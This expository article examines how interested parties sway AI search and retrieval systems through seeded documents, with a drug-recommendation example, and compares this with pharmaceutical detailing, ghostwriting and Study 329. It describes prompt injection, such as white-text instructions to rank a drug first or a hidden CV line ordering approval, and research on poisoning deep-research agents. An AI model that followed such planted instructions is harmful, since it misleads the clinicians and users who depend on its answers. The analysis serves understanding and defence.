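# Influence over AI decisions through the documents and inputs they consume

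## How outside documents enter an AI system's decision

An AI system that answers questions about the world mostly works from outside documents. It searches the web or a private library, copies passages and generates an answer from them. Some of the people who write those documents have a stake in the answer. A drug company wants prescriptions, a hotel wants bookings, and a government at war wants its account of the war to circulate. An *interested party* is any person, company or state that gains if a decision goes a particular way. *Seeded content* is text that an interested party publishes or edits so that an AI system will find it and change its answer.

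Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model uses them to answer it. AI search services such as ChatGPT's search mode, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity apply this design to the web and return written answers with citations. Clinicians have their own tools, including OpenEvidence, which retrieves published medical research. According to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, it is free to use and funded by advertising and venture capital.

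### From a question to an answer

Suppose a doctor asks an AI system which of four blood-pressure drugs, A, B, C or D, suits a 68-year-old patient with kidney disease, and that the maker of drug C has published a lot about the drug online.

A language model usually rewrites the doctor's question into several queries for the search engine, perhaps "first-line blood pressure drug kidney disease guideline" and "drug C kidney function trial". OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives a similar example, in which a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on immune cells. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, which is a specific drug, so the name presumably came from the first results, which means that a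 page retrieved early can influence later searches.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, measured this step by sending 651 questions about US home internet service to the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4 nano with web search on. The model wrote about four queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. In 28% of the queries, it added a brand the user had not named. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment of the whole pipeline, describes a variant that goes further, in which the model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches for text that resembles it. That variant should favor pages that already read like answers.

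The search engine then finds pages that match the queries by shared words, similarity of meaning, or both, and ranks them. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese search company Baidu has changed its ranking for AI answers. Ordinary web search scores a page on relevance, authority, freshness and quality of presentation, and leaves the user to click, compare and judge. Baidu's AI search first estimates whether a page contains information that would help build an answer, then whether that information is trustworthy. To assess trustworthiness, it considers the source, whether the information still holds at the time of the question, and whether outside evidence supports the page's factual claims.

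The source test is awkward for the four-drug question because it can treat a company more leniently than a physician. A physician's personal page on how often to take ibuprofen can pass only after a check of the physician's field and record, while government and enterprise websites pass directly if their authority rating is high enough. The maker of drug C has an enterprise website, so it could pass as a source this way, though its claims would still face the evidence check.

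After ranking, the system has to fit what it found into the language model's limited *context*, which is all the text the model takes as input when it produces an answer. *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition* (2026) describes a small open system that writes three versions of the question and fetches up to ten documents for each. Fewer than 30 remain once it drops duplicates. A second model reranks these, and the system keeps the top documents up to a limit of 5,000 words. The model that writes the answer never receives the rest, which might include the trial that found drug A just as good.

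That model now generates a recommendation with citations. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's searches returned 26 pages per question on average and the answer cited three. Every page it cited came from those searches. The doctor sees three links and a paragraph. In an ordinary search, the doctor would have read and compared the pages, and might have noticed that two came from the same company. Zhong and colleagues seem right to argue that an unreliable source is harder to detect once the model has incorporated it into a fluent answer.

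### What an agent adds

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, email or payment. A deep-research agent runs many searches on one question and writes a cited report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines three open systems of this type. One of them, STORM, simulates three researchers with different perspectives and gives each three turns of searching. It collected an average of 28 distinct pages per question. Another, Co-STORM, keeps passages that it did not use in one turn and can bring them back in a later one.

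More searching gives the agent more chances to find a single bad page, though it may also dilute that page's influence by turning up other sources. The agent stores interim findings and writes its report from them, so a claim about drug C that is stored early can shape later stages even after the page it came from is no longer in the agent's context.

Some agents also carry memory from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's example, when a user who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. This is convenient, but a stored detail also affects searches the user never connected with it. A note that a clinic prefers once-daily tablets would skew the search on the four-drug question before the agent had retrieved any pages.

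AI systems can also take actions. ChatGPT can find a restaurant table and take the user through the booking, though the user still confirms the details. An agent in a clinic might draft the prescription or fill in the insurer's form. When a document influences a written answer, a person still decides whether to act on it. An agent may bypass some of that human review, depending on which steps its designers let it take alone.

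### One stream of text

Language models are less able than people to distinguish their instructions from other text they read, such as a brochure, because of how they take in text.

Before the model produces an answer, the software joins several pieces of text end to end: the developer's instructions, the doctor's question, any stored memories, and the passages from the web. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Unlike a language model, a database engine can hold a command and a customer's name in separate slots, so that it never executes the name as a command, whatever the name contains.

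Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the user and which comes from a tool such as web search, and they train the model to use tool text as information and never follow instructions in it. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source of text largely by how it sounds. They trained a classifier to detect from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage, using identical passages in different tags so that only the tag differed. When text inside tool tags sounded like a user, the classifier still mostly labeled it as user text.

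Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, show mathematically that such models cannot perfectly guarantee the separation of instructions from data. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "should" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. They compare this to computers that keep programs and data in the same memory, a design that let attackers pass off data as code for decades. Their theorem does not show that partial defenses fail. For the model's deeper layers, where context has altered the embeddings, it assumes the overlap between trusted and untrusted text instead of deriving it. Shared embeddings are also a design choice. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave tokens from documents different embeddings, and their models became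 better at separating instructions from data.

Retrieval is meant to let documents change a model's answer, even if the model never mistakes a document for an instruction. An honest trial report on drug C should change the model's recommendation, and a model that can't recognize a dishonest report has the same reason to let it do so.

### Four things to put in a document

The maker of drug C has roughly four options, and they differ in what a checker could find wrong with the page.

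A publisher can mislead an AI system with true facts by leaving others out. For example, a page might report a trial in which drug C lowered blood pressure more than a placebo but omit the trial in which it did no better than drug A. The evidence test that Zhong and colleagues describe would not detect the omission, because it only sorts the claims a page makes into corroborated, contradicted or unresolved.

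A document can promote drug C through persuasive framing without changing the facts, for instance by calling it "the modern first choice for older patients" in a confident tone and quoting a professor. It can make false claims, such as that a national guideline recommends drug C when the guideline does not. It can also contain hidden instructions, such as a line of white text on a white background telling any AI system to rank drug C first. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains an invisible sentence ordering the recruiter's software to approve the CV for interview. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, meaning text inside a document that the model follows as if its user or operator had written it.

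Selection and framing are ordinary, lawful marketing in most trades. Medicines are partly an exception. US rules require prescription drug advertisements to present risks along with benefits, and the European Union forbids advertising prescription drugs to the public. False claims about a product count as deceptive advertising in most countries. Nearly everyone who works on computer security considers hidden instructions attacks, but it is much less clear whether white text on a company's own website breaks any computer-crime law.

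The boundary is less clear when the audience is a machine. Google counts attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in its search as spam, as it does hidden text. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates that wording to May 15, 2026 and notes that it extended existing rules without adding new ones. These rules are Google's conditions for appearing in its results and have no legal force. Google encourages site owners to write useful pages that its AI features can draw on, but it treats pages for every variant of a query as abuse if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. Because the rules depend on purpose, two companies could publish much the same page about drug C and only one of them would be breaking the rules.

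Regulators have disputed the line as well. Google has a policy against third parties placing commercial content on a trusted website mainly to borrow its reputation, as with a casino advertisement on a medical site. After talks with the European Commission, Google announced a different approach for Europe in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google's staff can penalize a page that breaks the rule elsewhere, but in Europe Google may instead rank that part of the site separately, on its own merits. Google said it still worried that an overbroad reading of EU competition law could stop it from dealing with real manipulation.

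Researchers disagree about what to call an attack. Zhang and colleagues use the word when someone adds a promotional comment to a Reddit thread using only the comment box. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used posts on public platforms to promote a concept they had invented, and in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* they describe this as ordinary publication within the platforms' policies. The two actions are nearly identical, so it seems more useful to ask what a document contains and who paid for it than whether to call it an attack.

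### Exposure and uptake

For seeded content to matter, two things have to happen. *Exposure* is the event that the content reaches the model's context. *Uptake* is the event that the model, once exposed, repeats or acts on it. The chance of influence is the product of the two:

P(influence) = P(exposure) × P(uptake given exposure)

The formula comes from Zhang and colleagues, who promoted made-up products and restaurants in simulated search results. These appeared in a report only when the altered text had reached the agent. In one test, an exposure rate of about 61% multiplied by an uptake rate of about 51% gave an overall rate of 31%. Separating the two rates is useful because exposure depends on search ranking and the choice of website, while uptake depends on the wording of the passage and the model's tendencies.

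For real products the formula needs care, since a model may recommend drug C with no help from anyone. Say it does so in 25% of runs before the company publishes its page. Afterward the page reaches the context in 40% of runs, and in those runs the model recommends drug C 55% of the time. The overall rate becomes 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 37%. The page has added 12 points. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.55 gives 22%, nearly double the true effect, because it credits the page with recommendations that would have happened anyway. Uptake should therefore count only the cases in which the content made the difference, here 0.55 minus 0.25. (This assumes that the runs which retrieve the page were not already leaning toward drug C.)

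The correction is substantial for famous brands. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand the question had not mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand. Some of those names may have come from pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite, but brands that the model also recommended with search turned off were far more likely to appear. Tannenbaum's *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) adds a separate "prior" term for such mentions. He works for a company that sells AI visibility, and his data are observational, but the extra term is clearly needed.

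Studies measure different degrees of uptake: a citation, where the answer links to the page; a mention, where it names the product; and a changed decision, where a doctor prescribes or an agent orders something they would not have chosen otherwise. None of these guarantees the next. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) scored how much each cited page shaped the answer, and pages that supplied a definition or a comparison scored almost three times as high as pages cited only for reference. Zhang and colleagues show a report on Mexican restaurants near Austin that lists an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, as "highly recommended", but it appears after several real ones, and a reader might well choose the first. Most of the evidence concerns citations and mentions because they are easy to count automatically, so it can overstate how many decisions change.

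All of this concerns documents that a system retrieves while answering. Planting text in training data to change the model itself is a separate subject.

Exposure and uptake apply to human readers too, and researchers have documented them best in medicine. Drug companies have long tried to reach doctors like the one in the four-drug example through three channels. They send representatives to doctors' offices, a practice known as *detailing*. They pay for studies, and sometimes for *ghostwriting*, in which a hired writer drafts the paper and other people sign it without disclosing who wrote it. They also fund the organizations and experts who write treatment guidelines.

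## How drug company visits, meals and payments change prescribing

Drug companies spent more than $27 billion on marketing in the United States in 2012. About $15 billion of that paid for face-to-face promotion to doctors, and companies gave away free samples worth another $5.7 billion. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020) cite these figures in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, one of the more careful studies of whether such spending changes what doctors prescribe.

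### How detailing works

A company first has to decide which doctors to visit. In *Following the Script*, Fugh-Berman and Ahari (2007) describe how US companies did this with prescription records. Data firms bought the records from pharmacies, and the largest of them, IMS Health, obtained about 70% of the prescriptions filled in community pharmacies. The records left out patients' names and sometimes identified doctors only by number, but the American Medical Association licensed out a database that matched the numbers to names. A company could then pick the doctors who prescribed heavily in its drug's class, and check afterward whether a visit had paid off. (Someone who publishes a page to influence an AI system can run a similar check by putting the same question to the system before and after.)

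Visits are usually short. A representative brings lunch for the office, makes one or two points about a drug, answers questions, leaves samples and comes back later with much the same message. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that doctors who received a recorded payment for a drug received an average of 2.8 over twelve months, including the first. More than 95% of the payments were food, worth $16 on average. Outsiders seldom learn what representatives say. Steinman, Harper and colleagues (2007) could study this in *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin* because a lawsuit revealed forms that 97 doctors had filled in after visits. The lawsuit concerned off-label promotion, meaning promotion for uses that regulators had not approved.

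Free samples influence the first prescription, which matters because a patient who does well on a brand-name drug has little reason to switch. A Vermont survey asked doctors and other prescribers to choose a treatment for a hypothetical patient with high blood pressure. Those with samples in their clinics were much less likely to choose a thiazide diuretic, the type of drug that guidelines preferred. Companies also pay doctors for consulting, travel and talks to colleagues about a drug. These payments are far less common than meals but much larger, and the audience at a talk may trust a fellow doctor more than a salesperson.

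Drug companies now combine visits with digital channels, but *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* (2026) concludes that the personal relationship with the representative is still the main influence on what doctors intend to prescribe.

### Doctors who meet companies prescribe more of their drugs

Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues (2017), in *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, reviewed 19 studies of practicing doctors, including the Vermont survey. In 15 of them, contact with companies consistently went with more prescribing of the promoted drug, worse prescribing or higher costs. The other four had mixed results. Six studies reported data that the reviewers could pool, and these gave an odds ratio of 2.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 3.50. (The odds of an event are its probability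 divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups.)

Brax and colleagues rated this evidence as moderate on GRADE, a standard scale of confidence in a body of research. The rating is weaker than it sounds because they started the observational studies at "high", then marked the evidence down for bias and inconsistency. GRADE normally starts such studies at "low" when the question is whether a treatment works, but they chose "high" because they asked only whether contact and prescribing go together. Thirteen of the 19 studies were cross-sectional, so they compared doctors at one point in time and could not show whether the contact or the prescribing came first.

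Some older results are large but hard to interpret. In one study from the late 1980s, a company flew ten doctors and their partners to a resort for a symposium on a new antibiotic. Average use of the drug rose from 81 prescriptions before the trip to 272 after it, according to Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues (2010), in *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing*. But because the drug was new, its use might have risen without the trip, and the study did not account for advertisements, sales visits or journal articles that reached the same doctors.

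Much larger datasets became available after a US law began requiring companies, in 2013, to report their payments to a public database, Open Payments. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) linked this database to the prescriptions that 279,669 doctors wrote under Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans. The study covered the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting the drug prescribed it more than doctors who had accepted none. The meals were typically worth less than $20. Prescribing rates were higher still among doctors who had accepted more meals or more expensive ones. The researchers adjusted for factors including specialty, region and each doctor's general preference for brand-name drugs,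 according to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe Certain Brand-name Drugs*.

Odds ratios are easy to misread, so it is worth converting one into prescriptions. Nebivolol, a blood pressure drug, had 3.3% of the prescriptions in its class, which gives odds of 0.033 ÷ 0.967, or 0.034. Doctors who had accepted one meal had odds 1.70 times as high, or 0.058. Converting back to a probability gives 0.058 ÷ 1.058, or 5.5%. If 1,000 patients each receive one prescription from the class, 55 of them get nebivolol instead of 33, a difference of 22. In general, for a starting share p and an odds ratio OR:

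new share = (OR × p) ÷ (1 − p + OR × p)

The same calculation for all four drugs gives:

| Drug | Share of its class | Odds ratio for one meal | Implied share | Extra prescriptions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% | 14 |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% | 22 |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% | 8 |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% | 7 |

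The results are approximate because the starting shares are averages that include doctors who had accepted meals. Even so, desvenlafaxine has the largest odds ratio but the fewest extra prescriptions, because few doctors prescribed it to begin with.

*Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* (Sharma, Vadhariya and colleagues, 2018) examined six expensive brand-name drugs that had cheaper and similarly effective alternatives. One was a pill that combines ibuprofen with a stomach-acid drug and costs about $26 a day. Doctors who had received payments from its manufacturer had 8.06 times the odds of prescribing it compared with doctors who had not. However, only 116 doctors in the data prescribed the pill, while 104,759 prescribed plain ibuprofen.

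Companies choose whom to pay, which weakens all these comparisons. Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing Costs*, found that doctors who received more industry money had higher drug costs per patient in each of 12 specialties. But they point out that doctors at teaching hospitals may both use newer drugs and have more dealings with industry, even if neither causes the other.

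*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* (2021) matched paid and unpaid doctors on their characteristics, 102,590 doctors in all. Those who received payments for long-acting insulin in 2016 had about 58 more insulin claims in 2017 than those who did not. But the change in claims from 2016 to 2017 differed by only 2.4 between the two groups, so nearly all of the gap already existed in 2016. Earlier payments may have caused some of it, but comparing only the 2017 claims would attribute the whole gap to the 2016 payments.

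### What happens when visits stop or payments start

Between 2006 and 2012, some US teaching hospitals restricted sales visits. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared how prescribing changed among 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals and 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere. This design removes the effects of fixed differences between the groups and of trends that affected both.

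Drugs that companies promoted through visits had an average market share of 19.3% before the restrictions. Under the restrictions, that share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison doctors, while drugs without such promotion gained 0.84 points. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centers that limited gifts, limited company representatives' access to the building and set up enforcement, but at only one of the eight centers with weaker policies. Hospitals chose their own policies, so those with strict rules may have differed in other ways, but this is the pattern one would expect if the visits themselves affected prescribing.

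Carey, Lieber and Miller tracked prescriptions month by month from 2013 to 2015 and compared each doctor's use of a drug before and after the first payment tied to it. Doctors who never received a payment served as the control group. This method deals with much of the selection problem, because a doctor who always liked the drug would have prescribed it before the payment too. The drug C example needed the same correction, because some recommendations would have happened without the company's page.

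Before any payment, the two groups of doctors were on similar trends. Afterward, the number of patients taking the promoted drug rose by about 1.8% over the following year, or roughly 18 more for every 1,000 already taking it in a given month. Spending on the drug rose by 7.6%. The effect faded within about a year. Payments of $20 or less had nearly the same effect as the full range of payments, which is a problem for rules that ban only large gifts.

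The 1.8% increase is far smaller than the gap for nebivolol, whose share was about two-thirds higher among doctors who had accepted a meal. Selection probably explains much of the difference, but the two studies also covered different drugs, and comparing doctors captures the effects of years of earlier visits, which a before-and-after design leaves out. Carey, Lieber and Miller also list studies with credible designs and much larger estimates: 10% for small payments promoting blood thinners, about 14% for visits promoting an antipsychotic, and 73% for meals with cardiologists promoting a statin, a type of cholesterol drug. The direction of the effect seems settled, but its size clearly varies a great deal from drug to drug.

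Even on the small estimate, visits bring in more than they cost. Carey, Lieber and Miller estimate that one visit costs the company about $213, or $596 for the 2.8 visits a doctor typically receives in a year, and that the company gains about $3,050 in sales over the same period. They call this calculation speculative, but it helps explain why a company would keep paying for an effect that no individual doctor would notice.

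### Why doctors think it happens to other doctors

Most doctors do not think that drug company visits, meals and payments change their own prescribing. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* (Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach, 2017) collects surveys on the subject. In one from 1999, 61% of 105 trainee doctors in the United States said gifts and contact with representatives did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed other doctors were equally unaffected. Among 1,038 German medical students, 25% expected gifts to influence their own future prescribing and 45% expected gifts to influence their classmates'.

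Accepting more gifts does not seem to make doctors more wary. Canadian psychiatry trainees who had received more money and promotional items were more likely to believe that talking to representatives had no effect on them. Some doctors do report an effect, such as the 62% of 81 doctors surveyed at an Indian hospital who said that representatives affected their prescribing.

These answers do not prove that any particular doctor is mistaken, since some may well be unaffected. But it is hard to see how a doctor could know whether they are. Someone who writes two extra prescriptions in a hundred will have a clinical reason for each, and never sees what they would have prescribed without the visit. Fickweiler and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors often failed to notice false statements by company speakers.

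### Are patients worse off?

Switching from one good blood pressure drug to another costs money but may do no medical harm. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues, 2023) therefore examined four situations in which the promoted drug was a poor choice. Guidelines advised against two of the treatments, and the other two each cost more than an equally good alternative.

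The clearest result concerned denosumab, a bone drug, in men whose prostate cancer had spread but still responded to hormone treatment. Two trials of a similar drug had found no benefit for such patients, and denosumab can cause dangerously low calcium and death of bone in the jaw. The drug was given to 31.4% of patients whose oncologist had received no recent payment related to denosumab, and to 49.5% of those whose oncologist had received one. The median amount was $63. When the researchers compared patients of the same oncologist at times with and without a recent payment, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to 7.4.

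The within-doctor comparison also showed a rise of 1.7 points for nab-paclitaxel, an expensive version of a common chemotherapy drug. It showed no clear effect for the other two, white-blood-cell boosters for patients at low risk of infection and brand-name drugs with cheaper copies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that clear advice may protect doctors from drug company influence. A prominent campaign had told oncologists not to give the boosters to low-risk patients, while the best-known guideline on denosumab was less clearly worded.

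They also raise the possibility that the meal matters less than what the representative says over it. This matters for AI systems, which can't be influenced by meals or friendship. They may be exposed in the same way as doctors if the visits work mainly through one-sided information, but medicine's experience has little bearing on them if the main cause is gratitude. None of these studies can separate the two effects, because the meal and the sales talk nearly always come together.

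*Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) measured what happened to patients, which Mitchell and colleagues did not. It used Medicare records for cancer drugs that doctors administer themselves. Spending on a drug rose by about 4% in the year after a payment. Doctors also began treating patients who were already less likely to die, yet their patients' death rate did not fall. The estimate rules out a fall of more than about 0.74 percentage points within a year.

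According to the study, deaths should have fallen by about two points if the extra drugs worked as well as in trials. That seems too high, because it assumes that every patient of a paid doctor benefits. The number of patients on cancer drugs rose by only about 6%, and total spending on the drugs by about 9%. If a tenth of patients had their treatment changed, the expected fall would be nearer 0.2 points, which is too small for the main estimate to detect. A second estimate, which adjusts for how ill the patients were, rules out falls larger than about 0.2 points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

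### The case for detailing

Defenders of detailing say it helps busy doctors learn about useful new drugs sooner. There is some evidence for this. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* (2021) found that doctors took up new medicines less, and more slowly, where organizations or regions had restricted visits or other marketing. Even DeJong, who led the study of meals, and her co-author R. Adams Dudley warned in an editorial on the hospital restrictions that removing this source of education without replacing it carried risks, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Physician Prescribing Changed Following Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Detailing* (2017).

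Slower uptake is a loss only if the new drug is better than the old one. Carey, Lieber and Miller scored each drug in three classes, including statins, on how well it worked in trials, and found that the average effectiveness of what doctors prescribed did not change meaningfully after a payment. Once a brand's patent expired, doctors who had received payments for it also moved their patients to the generic version as quickly as other doctors did, which counts against the cruder claim that companies buy loyalty. The study of cancer drugs in unsuitable patients is harder to reconcile with the defense, since better-informed doctors should have used those drugs less.

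The benefit may depend on the drug's age. Carey, Lieber and Miller cite earlier research that found marketing mainly informs doctors for the first 6 to 14 months of a drug's life and mainly persuades them after that. If so, a ban on all visits would stop much of the later persuasion, but doctors would also lose some useful information early on.

### The same method without the sponsor

*Academic detailing* aims to inform prescribers through office visits like those of drug companies, but without a sales target. Pharmacists, nurses or doctors who work for a university, health system or government visit prescribers, make a few short points from an independent review of the evidence, and return to repeat them. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai at Harvard developed the approach in the early 1980s and modeled it on the companies' technique. Controlled trials have generally found modest improvements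 in prescribing, which suggests that short, repeated, personal messages can also work for honest purposes.

Such visits do not always work. In 2011 the Canadian province of Manitoba tried an approach closer to commercial detailing, using visits and free samples to promote a cheap generic statin. According to *The impact of a physician detailing and sampling program for generic atorvastatin*, the visits reached 31% of the doctors who prescribed statins, and those doctors accounted for 61% of the statins dispensed. Yet the province's total spending on statins did not change, and switching from other brands did not increase.

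Academic detailing is also hard to fund, because the savings go to whoever pays for the drugs, whereas a drug company recovers the cost of its visits through sales. Dudley has proposed that Medicare's administrators fund independent teaching about new drugs and measure how prescribing changes. Such a program would still have to rely on published trials, and if a sponsor has shaped those, an independent educator can pass on the sponsor's message without meeting a representative.

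## How ghostwritten and selectively published studies distort the evidence

Guideline panels, independent educators and AI search tools for clinicians all rely on published studies. Drug companies have influenced those studies through ghostwriting. They have also published favorable trials and held back others, or rewritten disappointing results to look good.

### Publication planning

*Publication planning* means deciding which articles and conference posters about a drug should appear, when, and with what marketing message. One of the fullest accounts of it comes from documents belonging to Wyeth, a drug company that sold hormone pills for menopause. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth over breast cancer, and the journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. Fugh-Berman (2010) used them to reconstruct the process in *The Haunting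 of Medical Journals*. She was a paid expert witness in the litigation, but the documents are public and she quotes them at length.

Wyeth's marketing department met monthly to discuss which papers it wanted. It hired DesignWrite, a medical communications company, to help choose the data, the journals and the academics who would appear as authors. A DesignWrite employee wrote the first draft and sent it to Wyeth. The named author first saw the paper as a second draft, which included Wyeth's comments. The author's comments, if any, went into a third draft. DesignWrite helped submit the paper and answered the journal's reviewers. After publication, Wyeth could mail copies to doctors or have its representatives deliver them. A review article cost Wyeth $20,000 at first and $25,000 later. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics were paid for signing.

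Journal articles also had a legal advantage over advertisements. A US drug company may not promote a drug for uses the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, but the FDA does not treat journal articles as promotion. A review could therefore suggest that hormones might prevent Alzheimer's disease, a claim Wyeth could not lawfully make in an advertisement.

Researchers can legitimately hire a writer. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* sees less cause for concern when the researchers control the data and the final analysis, and recommends only that they disclose what the writer did. The practice becomes a problem when a company controls the content and an academic is named as the author. Nobody knows how often this happens, because it is well hidden. *Medical Ghost-Writing* collects estimates that range from 11% to 50% of studies.

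### Wyeth's hormone papers

In the 1990s many doctors believed that hormones protected women's hearts. A randomized trial in 1998 found no benefit in women who already had heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial in healthy women, also found no protection, and found higher risks of breast cancer and stroke.

Between 1997 and 2003, DesignWrite produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products. Fugh-Berman compares the planned messages with the published text. At a meeting in 2000, the planners suggested John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two types of hormone in Wyeth's pill Prempro, cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter was instructed to discuss why progestins might not be responsible. The paper appeared under Eden's name in 2003 and described the epidemiologic results as "inconsistent"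 and the biological case against progestin as unproven.

Wyeth also planned to raise doubts about raloxifene, a competitor's osteoporosis drug. Because Wyeth was developing a drug of the same type, the planners decided to add that future versions might be better. A 2001 review then described these future versions as "eagerly anticipated".

Many of these sentences relied on selection and framing rather than plain falsehood, just as the page about drug C mentions only the trial against a placebo.

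The best-documented project was a journal supplement on hormones and breast health. Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for an expert meeting in 2001, the resulting supplement, and accreditation that let doctors count it toward their continuing education. One message planned for the talks was that the evidence linking hormones to breast cancer "is weak". The supplement was mailed to 128,000 physicians, and Wyeth bought another 1,500 copies for its sales force. It disclosed an educational grant from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite. It came with a test, and the expected answer to one question apparently called the danger to breast cancer survivors an "unsubstantiated hypothesis".

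Some academics resisted. One found factual errors in the outline for her paper and refused to sign until DesignWrite had made the many changes she wanted. Another tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a coauthor. DesignWrite generally accepted revisions that left the marketing message intact.

It is harder to say how much all this changed prescribing. Fugh-Berman thinks the articles "almost certainly" contributed to millions of women using hormones they had no medical need for. That is plausible, but she has no comparison of doctors who read the articles with similar doctors who did not. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for sales visits.

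Ghostwriters also worked on papers about rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States*, Lacasse and Leo (2010) write that those papers probably contributed to injuries and deaths. Only 10 of the 50 medical centers they examined explicitly prohibited ghostwriting.

### Study 329

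Wyeth's review articles mostly interpreted other people's research. For Study 329, a company hired a writer to draft the report of its own trial, and the report presented the failed trial as a success.

SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents between 1994 and 1997. The 275 patients took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The trial's written plan, called the protocol, named two primary outcomes, meant to decide whether the drug worked, and six secondary ones. Paroxetine was not statistically significantly better than placebo on any of the eight.

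McHenry and Jureidini (2008), in *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting*, describe what happened next, drawing on sworn testimony and about 10,000 pages of company documents. A law firm suing GSK had paid them to analyze the documents, but not to write their paper. In 1998 the company set a goal of managing the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". It then hired another communications firm for $17,250, and a writer there, Sally Laden, drafted the article from a company synopsis.

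The article appeared in 2001. It listed 22 authors, with Martin Keller of Brown University first, and acknowledged Laden for "editorial assistance". McHenry and Jureidini concluded from the drafts that at least ten of the clinicians had contributed nothing recognizable to the content. Keller testified that the first draft came from his ideas and that Laden typed it up, but Laden testified that she wrote it alone, before she had spoken to him. The authors deny that the paper was ghostwritten, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

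Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, traced how the result changed. Besides the eight planned outcomes, the company tested at least 19 others, and four of those favored paroxetine. The published results table also had eight outcomes, but the four favorable ones had taken the place of four that failed. Testing many outcomes makes a lucky result likely. If a drug does nothing and each test has a 5% chance of looking significant anyway, the chance of at least one such result in 27 independent tests is

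1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

The outcomes in Study 329 overlapped, since they all measured the same patients' depression, so 75% is only a rough guide.

One primary outcome in the paroxetine trial was "response", defined as a patient's score on a standard depression scale falling by at least half or ending at 8 or below. The difference from placebo was not significant, with a p-value of 0.11. Counting only patients who ended at 8 or below gave a p-value of 0.02. The article stated that paroxetine had beaten placebo on response, but followed that claim with the figures for the narrower measure instead of those for response.

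The published article also reported less harm than the company's internal documents. The company's internal report recorded serious adverse events in 11 of 93 patients on paroxetine and 2 of 87 on placebo, and it classified suicidal thoughts and behavior as "emotional lability". A company scientist wrote a paragraph for the article saying that doctors had linked several kinds of event to the drug, including worsening depression and hostility. In the published version, they linked only one patient's headache to it. McHenry and Jureidini think someone inside the company made the change, but they could not establish who.

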